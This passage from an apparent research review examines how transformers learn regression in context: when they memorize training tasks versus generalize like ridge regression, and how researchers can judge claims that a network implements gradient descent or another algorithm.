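For any finite set of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average training loss. A network that behaves like ridge regression has therefore not fully minimized its training loss. When the number of training tasks is above the threshold, more training brings the network closer to ridge regression rather than to the memorizing predictor, so Raventós and colleagues call its behaviour non-Bayesian. However, ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian distribution from which the training tasks were drawn, so whether the behaviour counts as non-Bayesian depends on the choice of prior.

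The advantage of memorizing shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In this setting, the first label provides about 2.5 bits of information about the task, and later labels provide less. By a rough count, it takes three examples to identify one of 64 tasks and about seven to identify one of 32,768. By then, ridge regression has nearly as many examples as there are dimensions.

Imprecise memory does not fully explain the switch. Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and they tuned the cloud's width for new tasks. The network still did better than the blurred predictor on those tasks.

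The network also does not need a training task close to every new one. In a larger network, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers to the smaller network or enlarging its hidden state raised the threshold.

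*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks come from, rather than by the number of tasks. Under this definition, greater diversity speeds up training, because the model first learns what the tasks share and then learns the differences quickly. Greater diversity also lets the model solve tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution.

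As with the earlier matches to ridge regression, these results do not identify the algorithm behind the answers.

### Changes of strategy during training

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that a network can learn to solve new tasks and then lose this ability. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell to that of ridge regression, then rose and ended training between the errors of the two predictors.

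This reversal occurs later when there are more tasks. In the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, the time at which it was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks almost doubled that time. With more than 1,024 tasks, no reversal occurred during training.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025) call the temporary phase "transient ridge". They trained two-layer transformers in the same 8-dimensional setting, with half the noise variance. Each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so the researchers could compare every network on the same task. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor.

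| Study | Memorizing predictor at the end | In between | Ridge regression at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | up to about 64 tasks | up to about 16,384 | 32,768 or more |
| Panwar and colleagues | up to 64 | 128 to 2,048 | 4,096 or more |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | up to 128 | 182 and 256 | 362 or more |

The boundaries are not directly comparable, because the first row is based on the effect of further training and the other two on the final predictions. Still, the number of parameters alone does not seem to determine the switch. The two-layer network switches to ridge regression with far fewer tasks than the eight-layer one, even though it has 2.65 million parameters and the eight-layer network has roughly 1.6 million in its layers.

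Carroll and colleagues also looked for the main ways predictions differed across all their networks and stages of training, without specifying the two predictors in advance. The second most important direction of variation matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. Training on few tasks led straight to the memorizing predictor, but training took a wider detour towards ridge regression as the number of tasks increased. The first two directions explain only 27.5% of the variation, so they capture only part of how the networks changed.

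Similar changes occur outside regression. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They describe four strategies. A network can use the frequencies of either single states or transitions between states, either to find similar training chains or to estimate a new chain directly.

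A weighted average of the four strategies matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, the network first estimated new chains from state frequencies, then from transition frequencies, and finally relied on the training chains instead. When fitted only on training chains, the average's weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

Park and colleagues could also reconstruct the training chains from neurons in the feed-forward layers after the network had returned to memorized chains, but not while it was estimating new ones. This suggests the change in predictions reflects a change in what the network stores.

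### The trade-off between fit and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics about two solutions with different losses and complexities. After $n$ samples, the more complex but more accurate solution becomes preferable once

$$n\,\Delta\ell>\Delta\lambda\,\ln n ,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is its advantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ its additional complexity. For example, with $\Delta\lambda=50$ and $\Delta\ell=0.01$, the switch comes after about 55,000 samples. If more tasks reduce the advantage in loss to 0.001, it comes after about 670,000.

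To estimate complexity, they slightly changed a trained network's weights and measured how much its loss rose. A solution counts as simple if many such changes barely raise the loss. As expected, the complexity of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge-like networks at about the point where transient ridge appeared. Beyond 32 tasks, it unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that those networks had only partially memorized their tasks.

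The theory also predicts that networks will always eventually converge to the memorizing solution. In practice, networks above the threshold stayed with ridge regression, and Carroll and colleagues could not determine why. The theory describes Bayesian inference, so it may not fully apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula for a network's predictions. After $T$ training steps, the prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the memorizing one has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and

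$$\eta=\gamma\,T^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss. Each $K$ estimates a predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data needed to run it. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so its $K$ grows with $M$. The complexity term, which favours ridge regression, dominates early in training, and the loss term dominates later.

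The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to sets of 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. On regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It also implies that the time until a network switches back to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Their experiments on a simpler task, estimating frequencies from random draws, largely confirmed this. When the two predictors give nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the switch may take longer than any practical training run.

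Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorizing, which the formula represents with a smaller $\beta$. Park and colleagues also found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it began to estimate new chains from transitions.

This is strong evidence of how predictions change, but weaker evidence of why. Compressed code size is only a rough guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn, and in three classification experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply one of the sizes by five. A good fit to a weighted average also does not show that the network runs both predictors and averages their answers.

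Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that training above the threshold takes a network only towards ridge regression. In their 8-dimensional networks with 256 or 512 tasks, predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. A reduction in random error alone would not explain this difference. But these runs lasted 100,000 steps and did not show a return to memorizing, and Raventós and colleagues saw none in runs of 2 million steps. It is still unclear whether the threshold is permanent or only marks a very slow change.

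Limited capacity could make generalization permanent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on more than about 256 Markov chains memorized only some of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests that networks trained on more than about 5,000 chains would memorize none.

The trade-off between old and new tasks also appears in models that don't learn their own internal features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the same two solutions in kernel regression, which compares whole prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner with one that learns features, on labels that depend on a single projection of the input. Training on more tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new tasks for both learners. The kernel learner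 became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

### Several families of tasks

A network may also have to handle different kinds of regression, such as problems with many nonzero weights and those with only a few. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves by construction that one transformer can contain several estimators and choose between them in context. One of its mechanisms fits each estimator to some of the examples, measures its error on the rest and uses the one with the lowest error. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers handle such mixtures well, but their accuracy alone does not show that training finds this mechanism.

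Panwar and colleagues argue that a separate selection step is unnecessary. The Bayes-optimal prediction for a mixture is an average of the best predictions for each family, weighted according to how well each family explains the examples. They tested this in 10 dimensions with two equally common families. The first regression weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were drawn from a standard Gaussian in both. At every prompt length, a 12-layer transformer's errors and implicit weight vectors almost exactly matched those of the optimal average.

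This result also narrows down which algorithm the network could be using. Suppose the only example has a first input coordinate of 1, the other coordinates have a combined squared length of 9, and the label is 3. The optimal estimate of the first weight is then about 2.3. If the label is 6, the estimate rises only to 2.9. The candidate algorithms would all double their estimates when the label doubles, so the network must compute something more than any of them does alone. It also does not simply pick the likelier family, since it would then estimate 3 in both cases.

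The experiment does not rule out a softer form of selection. Computing the weights of the average amounts to recognizing the family, and a network could do this separately from solving the regression problem. Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of dense, sparse and sign-vector problems (in a sign-vector problem, every coefficient is 1 or −1). These transformers did as well as ones trained on a single family.

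Networks can also generalize to families that were not in their training data. Panwar and colleagues defined each family by 10 of the 55 possible products of two input coordinates, which gives about 29 billion families, and trained networks on 10 to 5,000 of them. The networks did poorly on new families when trained on few, but as the number of training families increased, they first approached least squares on all 55 products and then Lasso, a method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Gradient descent from zero on these products does not favour such solutions, so it does not explain the networks' advantage over least squares.

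Panwar and colleagues suggest that small transformers resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation to the Bayes-optimal prediction that their capacity allows. This has been proved for a single layer of linear attention on standard Gaussian data, but remains a hypothesis for deeper networks. If the hypothesis is right, networks of the same size should learn different approximations when trained on different tasks, as happened when linear attention trained on prompts with varying noise learned a more elaborate algorithm than GD++.

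## Same answers, same steps or same mechanism

A match between a network and an algorithm can support three claims. The weakest is that both give the same predictions, as deep transformers and ridge regression nearly do. A stronger claim is that their intermediate estimates also agree, which the layer-by-layer comparison with Newton's method tests. The strongest is that parts of the network carry out the algorithm's operations and that the network uses the results to produce its answer. The matching weights of a single linear attention layer support this claim. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from input to output through the network's internal states.

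Akyürek and colleagues describe their evidence using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns its representations and steps, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Akyürek and colleagues place their comparisons of predictions at the computational level and their probes at the algorithmic level. In a transformer, attention heads and weights take the place of the physical parts, so a claim about mechanism covers both the algorithmic and implementation levels.

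### Equal predictions from different steps

For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 5) and a ridge penalty of 1, the ridge formula adds the squared inputs and the penalty to get 6. It then adds the products of inputs and labels to get 13, and divides 13 by 6 to get a weight of about 2.17.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the same answer by adding one example at a time. After (1, 3), the weight is 3/2. With this weight, the prediction for the input 2 is 3, which is 2 too low. The update adds a third of that error to the weight, giving 2.17. If the examples arrive in the opposite order, the weight is 2 after one example and again 2.17 after both.

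The two procedures give the same answer on every dataset, so comparing their final answers cannot distinguish them, but a network's depth can help. Each update depends on the result of the previous one, and the construction by Akyürek and colleagues uses a fixed number of layers per update. It would need at least 40 layers for 40 examples, but their main trained network had 16. That network therefore cannot be using this construction, although it could be using a method that combines several updates in one layer.

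### Equal estimates from different quantities

Two procedures can also make the same prediction at every step while storing different quantities. Gradient descent can store and update a weight, or it can store the residual labels and accumulate a prediction for one query. The table shows both versions for the same two examples, with a query of 4, no ridge penalty and a step size of 0.1 on the summed error.

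| Step | Stored weight | Weight × query | Stored residuals | Prediction added up from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.7, 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 7.8 | 1.05, 1.1 | 5.2 + 2.6 = 7.8 |

Even if a network's predictions matched gradient descent perfectly at every layer, it could be running either the residual-based construction of von Oswald and colleagues or the weight-based one of Akyürek and colleagues. A late query would distinguish them. If a second query, 10, arrived after step 2, the version with a stored weight could answer 19.5 immediately, while the version with residuals would have to process the new query from the start.

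### One formula with two names

For a single gradient descent step from a weight of zero, even the network's components can fit two descriptions, because the prediction is also a sum of the labels weighted by each input's similarity to the query. One can say that the network learns the weight 1.3 and applies it, or that it matches the query with similar inputs without learning anything. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the two descriptions remain equivalent if a feed-forward network transforms the inputs first.

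Two networks would have different mechanisms if one computed 1.3 and then multiplied it by 4, while the other computed the similarities first. A linear attention layer computes the similarities first, and this sequence of operations can be described as either learning or similarity matching. Both descriptions predict the same result for any change to the layer's parts, so for this layer they describe the same mechanism.

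The two descriptions give different answers for more than one layer. Similarity matching, taken literally, would use the original labels in every layer and add 5.2 each time, reaching 15.6 after three layers. Gradient descent uses the residuals and reaches 9.1, approaching the least-squares answer of 10.4. Deeper linear attention networks pass on residuals, so the gradient descent description fits them better.

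### How fitted choices inflate agreement

Most comparisons involve constants that researchers fit to data, and each additional constant makes a match easier. Suppose the data have two eigenvalues, 1 and 4, and gradient descent takes two steps. If both steps share a step size, the best choice is 0.4, which leaves 36% of the error in each direction. With separate step sizes of 1 and 1/4, the two steps remove the error completely. Both procedures are "two steps of gradient descent", but a network that solved the problem exactly in two layers would match only the second.

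Fitted constants help less on real prompts, because the eigenvalues vary. Von Oswald and colleagues also fitted only ten constants for their five-layer model, whose matrix products have 1,210 entries. Some fitting is necessary because training also chooses the network's step sizes, so a comparison with arbitrary fixed constants could reject a network that does run gradient descent.

Fitting the algorithm's constants to the network's outputs builds in some of the agreement between them. Fitting the constants for accuracy on regression problems avoids this, but some agreement is still expected because the network and the algorithm have been optimized for the same goal. Retraining a readout for each layer, or choosing the best-matching number of steps afterwards, also makes a match easier to get.

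The choice of similarity measure also matters. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the weight vectors (1, 2) and (0.1, 0.2) get a perfect score even though their predictions differ tenfold. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a less obvious problem in a study that compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in language models. That study compared how each procedure changed a hidden state from its value without examples, but it first rescaled all the states to length 1. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25 instead of 0, because part of the shared original state remains in both differences. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

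They also tested untrained networks, which cannot have learned any algorithm. On five datasets, the corrected similarity averaged about 0.09 for both trained and untrained networks. A second measure, based on changes in attention, separated them somewhat, with averages of 0.22 and 0.15 respectively. These results show why a similarity score means little without a baseline, though they concern the hypothesis of fine-tuning an entire language model, not gradient descent on a small regression problem.

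To make a comparison fair, researchers should settle the following before they examine the network:

- which algorithms they will compare, including close relatives such as GD++ and Newton iteration, and how many steps each may take per layer
- how many constants each algorithm may have, and which separate set of problems they will use to fit them
- which measure they will use, and whether it responds to differences in size as well as direction
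- which prompts they will test, including some on which the candidates disagree

An untrained network provides a lower reference point. Networks trained from different random seeds provide an upper one, because an algorithm is unlikely to match a network much better than retrained copies of that network do.

### Criteria for using an intermediate quantity

Even a fair comparison cannot show that a network uses the quantities it appears to compute. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, the published version of their study of simple regression, propose four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method that has a characteristic intermediate quantity:

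1. A probe can read the quantity from the hidden states.
2. Networks that encode it better also predict better.
3. It explains almost all the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing it in the hidden states changes the output as the method predicts.

They describe the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The third involves no intervention, so they infer causation by arguing that a network would be unlikely to encode a quantity in a hidden state if it did not use it.

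For their regression problem, $y=wx$, the quantity is the weight $w$. Networks that predicted better generally encoded $w$ more accurately, and in the best ones, the encoding and the predictions improved together as the number of examples grew. The weight also often explained much of the variation in a hidden state. But changing the encoded weight, the strongest test, worked fully in only 4 of the 25 networks.

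Kantamneni and colleagues present the fourth criterion as an "if and only if" condition, which would mean that the networks where the change failed do not use $w$. This is too strict, because the new hidden state is reconstructed from $w$ and $w^2$ and may lack other information that later layers need. Even when the change succeeds, it may show only that the network applies a weight, not which algorithm found it.

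Their experiments on a physics problem include a useful check for this kind of overlap. They trained 25 networks to predict the motion of a frictionless oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Three methods could solve the task, each using its own matrix. The matrix exponential gives the next position and velocity exactly, while the other two are approximations. Using probes, they found all three matrices, with scores of 0.84 for the matrix exponential and 0.67 and 0.66 for the others.

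Kantamneni and colleagues then generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these states as on the real ones, so their scores on the trained networks could be a by-product of the matrix exponential. Interventions also gave more support to the matrix exponential. When the researchers replaced hidden states with reconstructions from it, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing, compared with 11 for each alternative. The evidence was much weaker when the oscillator had friction, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states.

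The same check would be valuable for regression. Researchers could generate hidden states from GD++ and test probes for Newton iteration on them. If those probes scored as well as they do on a trained network, their success on the network would not be evidence that it uses Newton's method.

### More than one explanation for the same network

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. To test for such a map, researchers copy part of a hidden state from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a necessary condition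 for a valid interpretation, but notes that it doesn't allow for partial matches. This makes it hard to apply to regression networks, which at best run an algorithm approximately.

Whether a system counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a circuit with two pairs of inputs. It checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. A second circuit checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The first pair's result and the final answer together still determine whether the second pair matches. If any map is allowed, the second circuit therefore implements the first one's algorithm, though many people would say it works differently.

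The two versions of gradient descent are related in a similar way. After one step, the residual of the example (1, 3) is 1.7, so one can recover the stored weight as $(3-1.7)/1=1.3$. This calculation divides by the input, so it is not a linear map. One could therefore conclude that the two versions have the same mechanism if any map is allowed, but different mechanisms if only linear maps are.

The test becomes meaningless if there is no restriction on the map between network and algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that some map aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions, including that the network has enough room for the algorithm and that no layer loses information about the input. In their experiments, flexible maps perfectly aligned language models with an algorithm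 for a simple language task even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after the model had been fully trained. Researchers should therefore also fix the class of maps in advance. Allowing only linear maps is reasonable, but it could miss a real match, since the probes of Akyürek and colleagues suggest that deep networks trained on regression encode the regression weights nonlinearly.

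Restrictions do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 different parts of it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

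XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, which rule out few explanations. Regression algorithms have to agree over a continuous range of inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained the network on more logic gates, up to four. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and a regression transformer is far larger than any network they could search.

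Training more networks can reveal variation like that found by Hagiwara, where separately trained networks seemed to use different methods to find the same line, but it cannot settle which of several explanations is right for one network if they all pass the same tests.

### The case for a behavioural standard

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that predicts or controls the network well enough for its purpose. Geiger and colleagues accept a very permissive definition of what it means to implement an algorithm, but argue that a good explanation must also help predict what the system will do in new situations.

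By this standard, a description can be useful even if the mechanism is uncertain. Describing a single linear attention layer as a gradient step correctly predicts that the layer will fail on larger inputs and diverge when repeated. The hypothesis that sequence models pair neighbouring observations and fit the pairs by least squares predicted an unusual error curve on prompts the models had never seen. Neither prediction depends on whether the network stores a weight vector.

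The standard is also demanding, because it shows when a description works only on familiar data. Least squares accurately describes a deep transformer on prompts like those in training, but wrongly predicts that the transformer will handle labels ten times as large. One can still use the description if one states the range over which it holds.

Behaviour is less informative about what will happen when someone changes the network itself. Geiger and colleagues give further training as an example, since a description of current behaviour need not indicate how a network will adapt. Editing is another example, because correcting a wrong estimate halfway through a network requires knowing whether the network stores it as a weight vector or in the residuals of the individual examples.
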